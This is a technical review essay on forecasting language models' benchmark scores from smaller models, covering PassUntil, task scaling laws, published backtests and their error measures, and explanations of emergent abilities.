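Chance variation in the 1.5B model's score matters more for the nearby target. A score of 0.008125 is 13 passes in 1,600 attempts, and that count could easily vary by four by chance. With nine passes, the forecast for the target would be 0.011, and with 17 it would be 0.024. An evaluator with limited compute might therefore do better to use more of it on the largest of the small models, even though each answer from that model takes more compute.

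Problem 24 has plenty of passes, but its scores don't lie on a straight line. The 0.2B model scored 0.35, almost the same as the 0.5B model, but the line through the 0.5B and 1.5B models predicts 0.07. A line fitted to all six models gives a forecast of 0.81 for the target instead of 0.88. More sampling wouldn't settle which forecast is better, because success on this problem really did improve unevenly with model size.

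The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to the logit of accuracy, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a test where guessing scores zero, and finds that this behaves much like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on which the logit rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A sigmoid through the same two scores for problem 20 gives a forecast of 0.023 for the target, fairly close to the task scaling law's 0.018. For a model ten times larger, the sigmoid gives 0.82 and the task scaling law gives 0.18. Two scores are not enough to tell which curve is right, and over a long extrapolation the forecast depends mostly on which one is used.

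Krajewski and colleagues provide broader support for the task scaling law's shape by fitting $-\log Q = A/C^{\alpha}$, where $Q$ is accuracy and $C$ is training compute, to 12 benchmarks, using models of up to 17 billion parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, a step that Hu and colleagues had left to future work. They fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their results therefore support the formula at ordinary success rates but don't test it at the tiny ones that Hu and colleagues built PassUntil to measure.

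Other researchers doubt that any one formula can fit every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others plateau or get worse, and trains a neural network to extrapolate the curves instead. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 44% lower than a logistic formula's.

### One curve for the test or one for each problem

Hu and colleagues use the task scaling law in two ways. For a test-set-level fit, they average each model's PU over all problems and fit one line to the averages. For a problem-level fit, they fit a separate $c$ and $a$ to each problem, forecast each problem's solve probability for the larger model, and average the forecasts.

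The two methods disagree because an average of several task scaling curves is not a task scaling curve. On a test with only problems 24 and 20, the average score is 0.182 for the 0.5B model and 0.403 for the 1.5B model. A single line through these averages forecasts 0.495 for the 2.4B model. Forecasting each problem separately gives 0.884 and 0.018, which average 0.451.

The single line is too optimistic here. Nearly all of the past gain came from problem 24, which has little room left to improve. With problem 20 at 0.018, the larger model would have to pass problem 24 about 97% of the time to average 0.495. Hu and colleagues prefer problem-level fits for this reason, and their test-set-level forecasts for HumanEval were too high for both families. The size of the error depends on the mix of easy and hard problems, so a line that fits one test well may fail on another test of the same skill.

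The disadvantage of fitting each problem separately is that each curve rests on much less data. A test-set average over 164 problems smooths out luck on individual problems, while the forecast for problem 20 depends on a few passes. Averaging the forecasts cancels some of the errors, but not those that run in the same direction on many problems. Hu and colleagues also report that some problems didn't follow the task scaling law at all.

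### Problems with too few passes

Fitting a line to a problem takes non-zero scores from at least two models. On problem 20, the three smallest models scored zero, which the plot cannot show, and on harder problems even more of the models will have no passes. Leaving such problems out would be a mistake, because the larger model may pass some of them. Hu and colleagues fill the gap with the loss on the reference answer, the known correct solution that comes with the problem. An evaluator can compute this loss without generating any answers, and it is informative even when every sample fails. They proceed as follows:

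1. Compute each model's loss on the reference answer to every problem.
2. On the easier problems, which have both a loss and a non-zero PU, estimate how the two are related.
3. For each hard problem, extrapolate the loss from the small models to the 2.4B model.
4. Convert the forecast loss into a forecast PU, using the relation from the easier problems.

They describe the relation as linear and report it as "PU ~ 0.22L" for HumanEval in the code family. The formula makes sense if PU here stands for $-\log PU$ and $L$ for the total loss over the reference answer's tokens, since taken literally it would mean that models succeed more often as their loss rises. A model that assigns the reference program a probability of one in a trillion would then solve the problem with a probability of about 0.002.

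The coefficients are also consistent with the number of correct answers each task is likely to have. If the reference answer were the only correct one, $-\log PU$ would equal its loss, and the coefficient would be 1. The coefficient is 0.96 for Date Understanding, where answers are short and have a fixed format. It is 0.43 for Emoji Movie, where the model writes a line of reasoning before naming the film. For HumanEval, it is 0.22 in one family and 0.23 in the other. If this reading is right, the published coefficients are evidence that programming problems do not have a single dominant answer.

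Applying a relation from easier problems to harder ones can produce forecasts that are too high. Suppose two problems have the same reference loss, but one has many alternative solutions and the other has few. Small models are more likely to pass the first, so it helps set the relation, which then overestimates success on the second. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that problems with the same loss can have different PU values, and they treat the relation as only statistical.

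The step also makes the forecast depend on two successive fits, first from size to loss and then from loss to success, so an error in the first carries into the second. Krajewski and colleagues tested two-stage forecasts like this for whole benchmarks and found average relative errors above 6%, compared with about 2% when they fitted accuracy directly.

Hu and colleagues say that the loss is a practical aid that enough sampling would make unnecessary. This is true in principle, and their test-set-level fits do not use the loss. But their published problem-level forecasts, which include their most accurate forecasts overall, depend on reference losses. These results therefore do not show how well problem-level fits would do with sampling alone.

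### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject forecast three summaries of a test: the mean solve probability, the negative logarithm of that mean, and the mean of the negative logarithms. The first two are equivalent because each can be calculated from the other. The third differs because it takes the logarithm of each problem's solve probability before averaging.

The table shows all three for a test of two problems, using natural logarithms.

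| Solve probabilities | Mean | Minus the log of the mean | Mean of minus the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.4505 | 0.80 | 3.51 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.79 | 2.36 |
| 0.99 and 0.001 | 0.4955 | 0.70 | 3.46 |
| 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 3.51 |

On a test with two problems, where the model's success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001, the easy problem supplies 99.9% of the mean probability, while the hard one supplies 98.5% of the mean negative log. Making the model ten times more likely to solve the hard problem raises the mean probability by only 1% but cuts the mean negative log by a third. A forecast of the mean negative log cannot be converted into a pass rate, because different pass rates can give the same value. In the last row of the table, 3.51 fits both a test with a 45% pass rate and one with a 3% pass rate.

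Hu and colleagues aim to forecast the mean success probability across problems, and their test-set-level fit uses the negative logarithm of that mean. Krajewski and colleagues and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also use the negative logarithm of the mean. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, OpenAI instead forecast the mean of the negative logarithms of the per-problem success probabilities, as a power law in training compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues describe their formula as OpenAI's, and the two look almost identical, but theirs applies to the logarithm of the mean rather than the mean of the logarithms.

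OpenAI's choice has a theoretical advantage. If every problem follows the task scaling law with the same exponent, the mean of the negative log solve probabilities is exactly a power law, whatever the mix of easy and hard problems. The mean solve probability does not have this property, which is why the single line through problems 24 and 20 went wrong.

Averaging minus the log of each problem's solve probability lets the hardest problems dominate the result, though their probabilities are the most difficult to measure, and a single problem with no passes makes the average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and made a separate forecast for each group. Grouping also narrows the gap between the mean solve probability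 and the probability implied by the average of minus the logs. For two problems with solve probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the first is 0.015 and the second is 0.014.

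## How accurate have such forecasts been?

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4. The company fitted its power laws to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information from before the run. Registration matters because a forecaster who has already seen the result can choose the fit that comes closest to it, even unintentionally. Most later tests are backtests, in which researchers set aside a large model they already have and check how well smaller ones would have predicted its score.

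OpenAI describes its forecasts as very accurate but published only one of them. Its plot shows GPT-4 close to the fitted line on the third-easiest of six difficulty groups. If the groups were equal in size, this one contained about 25 of HumanEval's 164 problems. OpenAI says the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than forecast. It gives no error figure for any group.

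OpenAI does not explain why its forecast missed on the easiest group, but its formula has no term for failures that scale cannot remove, and such failures matter most on easy problems. Suppose GPT-4 fails 3% of its attempts because some problem statements are ambiguous. If the forecast pass rate is 0.30, the true rate would be 0.29, and the point would still lie almost on the line. If the forecast is 0.99, the true rate would be 0.96, and minus its logarithm would be four times the forecast value.

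The published forecast is also hard to use because a mean logarithm does not convert into a pass rate. GPT-4 passed 67% of HumanEval, but OpenAI published no forecast of that figure.

OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which simple extrapolation from smaller models would have failed. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's smaller models, so a trend line would have predicted a further drop for GPT-4, but its accuracy rose.

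### Eight forecasts for two 2.4B models

Hu and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale but published their numbers. The table gives their forecasts for the 2.4B model in each family, with errors as percentages of the measured score. Family 1 was trained on code alone.

| Test | Measured score | Forecast from one curve for the test | Error | Forecast from one curve per problem | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
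| HumanEval, family 1 | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | +9.3% | 0.05987 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, family 2 | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | +21.3% | 0.04402 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, family 2 | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | +9.0% | 0.00352 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, family 2 | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | −8.7% | 0.003112 | +19.3% |

Fitting each problem separately gave the better forecast in three of four cases. It greatly improved both HumanEval forecasts but more than doubled the error on Emoji Movie. All three problem-level forecasts for family 2 were too high. Forecasts would tend to be too high if the relation between reference loss and success, which Hu and colleagues estimated on easier problems, overestimates success on harder ones, but three forecasts are too few to establish the cause.

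These are good results for scores this low. Even the worst of the eight forecasts has the right order of magnitude. The 2.4B model passes an Emoji Movie problem about once in 380 attempts, so it would most likely have scored zero on a test with one attempt per problem.

### The 0.05% headline

Hu and colleagues highlight the most accurate of the eight forecasts in their abstract. It missed the measured HumanEval score by 0.05%. The gap of 0.00003 is smaller than the likely error in the measurement.

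If the measured score of 0.0599 came from 1,600 answers per problem, as the listed scores suggest, its standard error could be as large as 0.0005, depending on how the passes fall across problems. Even half of that would be about eight times the gap between the forecast and the measured score. If sampling instead stopped at the second pass on each problem, the standard error would be about a tenth of the score. A second measurement of the same model would probably have shown a larger error for the same forecast.

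Some of the agreement must therefore be luck, because a method with typical errors of around 3% will land within 0.05% of the target only about once in 75 attempts. The four problem-level errors together are a better guide to accuracy. They suggest that the method's forecasts are usually within a few per cent of the target but sometimes miss by about 20%.

Each family also has only one 2.4B model, so the results do not show how much its score would vary between training runs with different random seeds. Training loss spiked in both the 1.5B and 2.4B models, although Hu and colleagues found that it later returned to the level predicted by the scaling law.

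The main reservation is that these forecasts extrapolate only a short distance. Since both parameters and data grow along the model family, the 2.4B model used about 2.5 times as much compute as the 1.5B model. The paper's table also has no simple baseline, such as the 1.5B model's own score, so it doesn't show how much fitting a curve improves the forecast.

A small error in the fitted exponent matters little over that gap in model size, but much more over a large one. Suppose a forecaster knows the 1.5B model's pass rate exactly but has the exponent wrong by 0.05. If the larger model's true pass rate is 6%, the forecast will be roughly 5.6% or 6.4%, depending on the direction of the error. Over OpenAI's thousandfold gap in compute, which means about 32 times the parameters if data grow in proportion, the same error would give a forecast of 3.5% or 9.4%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge as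 a limitation that they made no forecasts for models of 10 billion parameters or more.

### A longer test on the Pythia models

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate, using the eight Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose Pythia because it has many saved checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training) with public training data and compute. They drew 128 problems at random from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled many answers and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers passes.

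The target was the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training. The researchers fitted a curve to all checkpoints below a compute limit, forecast the target's performance, then raised the limit and repeated. This shows how the error changes as the forecaster gets access to larger models.

They compared three formulas for $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$. The first uses training compute:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

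The second replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. The third uses the average probability that the model gives to the reference solutions. All the constants depend on $k$.

On GSM8K, the compute formula was reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% for $k = 1$ and $k = 100$. When the fit used only checkpoints with less compute than that, the error was larger and the fitted constants were unstable. A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fit the checkpoints more closely but did not significantly improve the forecast.

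That 10% is a percentage of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$, which makes forecasts for a weak model sound more accurate than they are. If the true pass rate is 3%, a 10% error on this scale means a forecast of 2.1% or 4.3%. Hu and colleagues' errors also look much smaller on this scale, where their worst forecast, 21% too high, has an error of 6%.

On GSM8K, the formula based on reference solutions had unusually stable fitted constants, which barely changed even when the researchers used only checkpoints trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. Its forecasts were still no more accurate overall than those of the other formulas. They were slightly better for small $k$ and slightly worse for large $k$. The formula also requires the probability that the target model assigns to the reference solutions. Forecasters must predict this probability before the model exists, which adds another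 source of error.

The stability held only partly on MATH, where the exponent in the reference-solution formula was stable over only about two orders of magnitude and the compute exponent over three. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say they do not know what determines this. They tested only the Pythia model family, so the limit of two orders of magnitude found on GSM8K may differ for other families.

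This is nevertheless the closest test of PassUntil's central idea by another group. Like Hu and colleagues, that group measured weak models by repeated sampling on problems with free-form answers, but they extrapolated much further. Their results support rough forecasts across a hundredfold increase in compute, with much larger errors than those in Hu and colleagues' table.

### Smaller errors at ordinary success rates

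Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion from 130 training runs. In their main test, they fitted their power law for the negative log of accuracy to runs below a compute threshold, then used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared the power law with a broken neural scaling law, a more flexible formula whose curve can bend once.

| Benchmark | Task | Error in percentage points | Relative error | Relative error, broken law |
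|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 1.9 | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
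| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 3.0 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.6 | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| LBPP | Harder programming | 1.5 | 13.4% | 6.7% |

The simple formula's average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score, compared with 2.5 points, or 5.0%, for the broken law. Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks. The broken law's extra flexibility therefore did not improve accuracy overall, but a forecaster who knew in advance which formula suited each benchmark would have done much better than with either alone.

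The five benchmarks at the bottom of the table are the most like those PassUntil is meant for, because the model has to write an answer that passes a test or matches a target. Their average relative error was 8.3%, compared with 2.1% for the other seven. Part of the difference arises because the same error in points is a larger share of a low score. An error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score on LBPP but 2% on PIQA.

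Krajewski and colleagues left out runs within five points of chance, so their forecasts start only after a model family has begun to succeed at the task. That rule would exclude most of Hu and colleagues' data, since even the 2.4B models in that study scored below 1% on Date Understanding and Emoji Movie. The Apple group acknowledges that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task.

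The training data also matter. Similar models trained on C4, which is ordinary web text, performed at chance on code and mathematics. Scores on eight benchmarks still rose more than ten points above chance, and the formula fitted them well. A curve fitted to models trained on one data mixture is therefore of little use for predicting how well a model trained on another will write code.

They also extended the formula to repeated attempts on HumanEval. Fitting it to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts per problem gave a relative error of 7.9% on the held-out results. A version with separate terms for parameters and data had an error of 6.4% when tested on larger runs and on models trained for an unusually long time.

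The broken law also did better than two-stage forecasts, which predict loss first and then use it to predict task performance. Its average relative error was 2.7%, compared with 2.0% for the simple formula and more than 6% for the two-stage methods. On ARC-Challenge, one two-stage method fit the smaller runs better than the broken law did but forecast the larger ones worse, so a close fit to small models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The simple formula's 2.0% error is less than half the 4.7% in the benchmark-by-benchmark results, although Krajewski and colleagues describe the same division between fitted and held-out runs. The ranking of the methods is probably more trustworthy than the exact figures.

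### Grouping problems that improve together

A single curve for a whole test mixes problems that improve at different rates, while a curve for each problem is based on few passes. As a compromise, Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance grouped problems by how their pass rates change with model size (*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, 2025). They then used eight models of up to 12 billion parameters to forecast the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model, which used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight.

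Their method has four steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to each problem from each small model, and repeat this at the checkpoints just before and after to smooth out fluctuations in training.
2. Group problems whose pass rates follow similar paths, with at least ten problems in each group. Set aside problems that no small model ever solves.
3. Fit a curve to each group, discard groups that show no dependable improvement, and forecast the target's average score on the rest.
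4. Convert that score into a score for the whole test, using a smooth curve that relates the two.

The curve in the third step adds two constants to the task scaling law, one for guessing and one for an upper limit on accuracy. The fourth step infers the score on the full test from the problems that are easier to forecast, whereas PassUntil samples until the hardest problems yield a pass. The forecastable problems made up about 94% of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of BIG-Bench Hard.

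Xu and colleagues compared their method with several others on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Mean error in percentage points | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss, then convert to accuracy | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| One broken scaling law per test | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Extrapolate pass rates, after OpenAI and Hu and colleagues | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| One exponential-type curve per test | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Full grouping method, without an outside model | 2.7 | 5.0 |
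| Grouping only, without steps that discard groups or convert scores | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Full grouping method, with an outside model | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The third row shows that a simple version of Hu and colleagues' approach forecast poorly, missing by 8.8 points on MATH, 7.3 on the programming test MBPP and 6.7 on GSM8K. Some of the eight tests are multiple-choice, whereas Hu and colleagues restricted PassUntil to tests where guessing scores zero. That difference doesn't explain the result, since the three largest misses on free-form tests were on mathematics and programming. However, the comparison does not test the full original method. Xu and colleagues used 100 attempts, far below PassUntil's caps, and they describe a forecast from overall pass rates rather than one that fits each problem and fills gaps with reference losses.

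The best result, an average error of 1.6 points, relied on more than small models. Xu and colleagues also used the scores of Qwen2-72B, an openly available model about the same size as their target, to set the curve in the last step. Without those scores, the average error was 2.7 points, only slightly better than the 3.1 points from using a single curve per test.

A forecaster who copied Qwen2-72B's eight scores would have missed the target model's scores by an average of 2.6 points, a smaller error than any of the four rival methods in the table had. No one could have known beforehand that the two models would score so similarly, but the comparison shows that a forecast can come within two or three points on familiar benchmarks without much understanding of scaling.

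Grouping seems to help. The version that groups problems without an outside model cut the average error from 3.1 points to 2.2. The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used groups from these models to forecast a model with a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which activates only part of its network for each token. The average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for one curve per test, and the error on MBPP reached 8.1.

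### How often is the curve smooth?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks. (This is Michael Hu, not the lead author of the PassUntil paper.) They found that as validation loss (the loss on text set aside from training) fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

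Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39% by sorting curves by their shape. They did not make forecasts from smaller models and check them against larger ones, so the figure is not a success rate in the sense that the other studies use. Later papers sometimes treat it as the share of forecasts that succeed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that only a minority of scaling laws extrapolate reliably.

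Their standard for a predictable curve was that performance becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed S-shaped curves as "breakthrough" because these are hard to extrapolate. But the task scaling law is S-shaped on ordinary axes and becomes straight only after taking two logarithms. So some tasks they counted as irregular might look regular on Hu and colleagues' plot, especially with finer measurements at the low end. Tasks on which larger models do worse would remain a problem under either approach.

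Their most useful evidence for forecasters is about small changes in the set-up. They compared two studies that shared ten tasks and several training datasets, and found that three tasks scaled differently between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the validation text could even reverse which training dataset appeared better for a task.

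So a forecaster cannot assume that a smooth curve in someone else's paper will reappear with a different prompt, dataset or answer format. Lourie and colleagues recommend that forecasters check each curve in their own setting, and they do not rule out that better measurement will make more tasks predictable.

### Forecasts from the start of a training run

In two of the 2026 tests, forecasters used a model's results partway through training to predict how it would do at the end. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but they can be made only after the model's training has started.

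The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the model's true future loss. The formula's error was around four times as large on Pythia and on a model that is not a standard transformer as it was on new runs of the models used to fit it. This supports Lourie and colleagues' warning about applying a curve fitted in one setting to another.

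The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true result 77.6% of the time. Such ranges would make the other studies easier to use. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, report average errors but no calibrated ranges, so a developer cannot tell which forecasts to trust.

Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy from how closely a model's token predictions agree with expert solutions. Within a training run, their forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. This suggests that a good intermediate measure can help, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found that using one made forecasts worse. The two groups used different measures and kinds of extrapolation, so their results don't directly conflict.

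### Why do the verdicts differ?

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers report errors. The table shows two of the misses described above on three scales.

| Forecast | Error in percentage points | Error relative to the score | Error relative to minus the log of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Emoji Movie: 0.31% forecast, 0.26% measured | 0.05 | 19% | 3% |
| Xu and colleagues, GSM8K: 2.7 points from a measured 88.6% | 2.7 | 3% | 25% |

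Each forecast can look excellent or poor, depending on the scale used to measure its error. Percentage points make forecasts of very low scores look better than they are, because even a forecast of zero for Emoji Movie would miss by only 0.26 points. The logarithmic scale does the same, but it also makes small misses near 100% look large. Percentage points are usually the most helpful measure for deciding whether a model will be reliable enough to use, while relative error is more informative for tracking the growth of a rare ability.

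Forecasts also differ in accuracy partly because they extrapolate over different distances. Hu and colleagues extrapolated over a 2.5-fold increase in compute, Krajewski and colleagues over up to 6.7-fold, and Xu and colleagues over 27-fold. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found their limit at about a hundredfold. OpenAI went beyond that limit with a thousandfold forecast, but it forecast groups of similar problems, left out the hardest ones, and could tune its whole training process to scale predictably. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues had to use models that others had trained for other purposes, and they suggest that grouping problems might improve their forecasts.

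The optimistic and pessimistic studies can both be right because they address different questions. Krajewski and colleagues asked how well a curve extrapolates within one carefully controlled model family once the models are clearly above chance, whereas Lourie and colleagues asked how often a task chosen from a wide range has a regular curve at all. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise associates reliable extrapolation from compute with controlled conditions, and notes that predictions of task performance are generally much noisier than predictions of loss.

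Some forecasts may also have failed because the small models were poorly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how loss scales in models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. They varied hyperparameters, settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried only four combinations at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law appeared, and with 256 it gave accurate forecasts.

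The smallest models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore tend to get small models that are further from their best achievable loss than the larger ones are. This makes the improvement with size look too steep, so the forecast for the next model is too optimistic.

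The same experiments suggest a reason for the large errors on Pythia. Developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of training to improve the final model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that including this step cut the squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used checkpoints from partway through training, before the learning rate had finished falling. Their two-orders-of-magnitude limit may therefore be partly due to using unfinished models, and a family trained to completion at every size might allow longer-range forecasts.

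## Does finer measurement make emergent abilities predictable?

PassUntil can show that a small model's success rate is above zero and that success rises smoothly with size. Neither finding guarantees that forecasters can predict a much larger model's performance from small ones. Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence depends on whether such a prediction is possible, so an ability can be emergent even if small models occasionally succeed at it.

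Small models' occasional successes are sometimes enough to forecast a jump in accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes three-digit addition as a striking jump, from 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On the log-minus-log plot, a line through the first two results forecasts 72% for the largest model. If the 1% is rounded, the forecast could be from 63% to 81%. The jump is therefore close to what the task scaling law predicts, although the forecast relies on the 13-billion-parameter model, which had already begun to succeed.

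Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which such a line would fail.

### Curves that slow down and curves that speed up

They classify tasks by the shape of $F(N) = \log(-\log PU)$ when plotted against $\log N$:

- If $F$ is a straight line, the task has scaling-law growth.
- If $F$ is convex, it has sub-scaling-law growth, and improvement slows relative to the task scaling law.
- If $F$ is concave, it has super-scaling-law growth, which they also call accelerated emergence.

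A curve with both convex and concave parts has mixed growth. On ordinary axes, convex, concave, and mixed curves can all look like a flat stretch followed by a steep climb, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. The difference matters for forecasting because a straight line fitted to small models will overestimate a larger model's performance if the curve is convex and underestimate it if the curve is concave.

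Hu and colleagues looked for these shapes in Unnatural In-context Learning, a set of eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from examples in its prompt. In the Dates task, for example, the model must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and in the Identity task it must repeat a list of letters. The researchers used 20 questions per task, put four worked examples in each prompt and sampled up to 100,000 answers to each question.

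Five of the eight curves were concave. The other three lacked one or two points because the smallest models never passed. Performance on Dates improved smoothly from the smallest model up, but the researchers describe the other curves as "a bit twisty".

The paper's appendix doesn't make clear whether the count of five includes 2-digits, a task that showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger models did worse. It could have been counted because a success rate that falls and then rises also traces a concave curve on this plot, though few people would call that acceleration. Another task, reversing a list of letters, showed slightly slowing growth, but it lacked results from the smallest models.

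More importantly, Hu and colleagues fitted these curves to results they already had. They did not forecast any of the results, and they write that they "still have a long way to go" before they can do so. The experiment therefore shows that finer measurement can reveal acceleration after the fact, but it gives no evidence that someone with only the smaller models could have known which tasks would accelerate.

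### Several steps slow the curve down

One popular explanation for emergence is that hard tasks require several steps, all of which must go right. Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot explain a concave curve if each step follows the task scaling law. The chance of passing every step is the product of the chances of passing each one, so the minus-logs add up:

$$F(N) = \log \sum_i c_i N^{-a_i}$$

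The second derivative of $F$ with respect to $\log N$ is the variance of the exponents $a_i$, with each step weighted by its share of the sum. A variance cannot be negative, so the curve is convex. If all the exponents are equal, the variance is zero and the curve is a straight line.

Suppose a task has two steps, and the negative log of the success probability is 4 for each step in the smallest model. Each increase in model size divides this value by 4 for one step and by 1.5 for the other. Over three increases, the total falls from 8 to 3.67, 2.03 and then 1.25, so it shrinks by factors of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.6. The faster-improving step soon adds little to the total, and further progress depends mostly on the slower one.

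The theorem shows only that multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps does not make overall success rise faster than the task scaling law allows. Success on multi-step tasks still climbs steeply on ordinary axes, which is the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues used such tasks to explain. The theorem also assumes that models of every size go through the same steps, so it doesn't cover a larger model that finds a shorter route or corrects an earlier mistake.

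### A better circuit can speed it up

Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model may contain several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation, and that any one of them may be able to solve the task. They took the idea from research on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule. If each circuit follows the task scaling law and the best one determines the result, then

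$$F(N) = \min_i\,(\log c_i - a_i \log N)$$

This curve is the lowest of several straight lines at each model size, so it is always concave. It follows the circuit that performs best in small models until a faster-improving circuit overtakes it.

The invented example in the table shows why this is a problem for forecasting. Each model is larger than the previous one by the same factor. From one model to the next, the negative log of the solve probability is divided by 1.2 for circuit A and by 2 for circuit B.

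| Model | Circuit A | Circuit B | Model's solve probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | practically zero | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 0.000000002 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.00005 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0067 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Success is above zero in every model and rises at every step. The first four points lie on a straight line, which gives a forecast of 13% for the seventh model, but the true figure is 54%. More sampling from the first four models would not improve the forecast, because circuit B has no effect on the score until it overtakes circuit A. Hu and colleagues also warn in their ethical statement that a stronger, unknown circuit may take over once a model is large enough.

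Real models may not work like this. The theorem requires the best circuit to decide every answer. (The paper calls this majority voting, but the formula takes the maximum.) If a model instead used each circuit a fixed share of the time, its success rate would be an average of the circuits' success rates, and the curve need not be concave throughout.

The theorem doesn't quite cover the formula the researchers fitted, either. That formula is a weighted average of two lines, one for each circuit, with more weight on the better circuit. The average bends towards faster growth near the point where the lines cross, but slightly towards slower growth far from it.

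The two-circuit formula fitted the data more closely than the task scaling law did, but this is weak evidence for circuits. The formula has four constants instead of two, and there were at most seven models to fit, so it would fit almost any bend in the data better, whatever the cause. Hu and colleagues call their validation "superficial" and say the underlying mechanism remains unknown.

Accelerated growth can also occur without competing circuits when a problem has many correct answers, but this is unlikely to explain the Dates task, where only one string is correct.

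### Mixing easy and hard problems can do it too

The curve for each of the eight tasks is an average over 20 questions. Hu and colleagues fitted only these averages because each task tests one skill, so its questions might not vary in difficulty. If the difficulty does vary, the average curve can accelerate even when no single question's curve does.

The following calculation, which is not from their paper, uses an easy problem with $c = 1$ and a hard problem with $c = 20$, both following the task scaling law with the same exponent. Each row is a model large enough to halve the negative log of the solve probability on both problems, compared with the row above. The last column shows how much the negative log of the average solve probability fell.

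| Easy problem | Hard problem | Average | Minus-log of the average fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | practically zero | 0.009 | – |
| 0.135 | practically zero | 0.068 | 1.74 |
| 0.368 | 0.000000002 | 0.184 | 1.59 |
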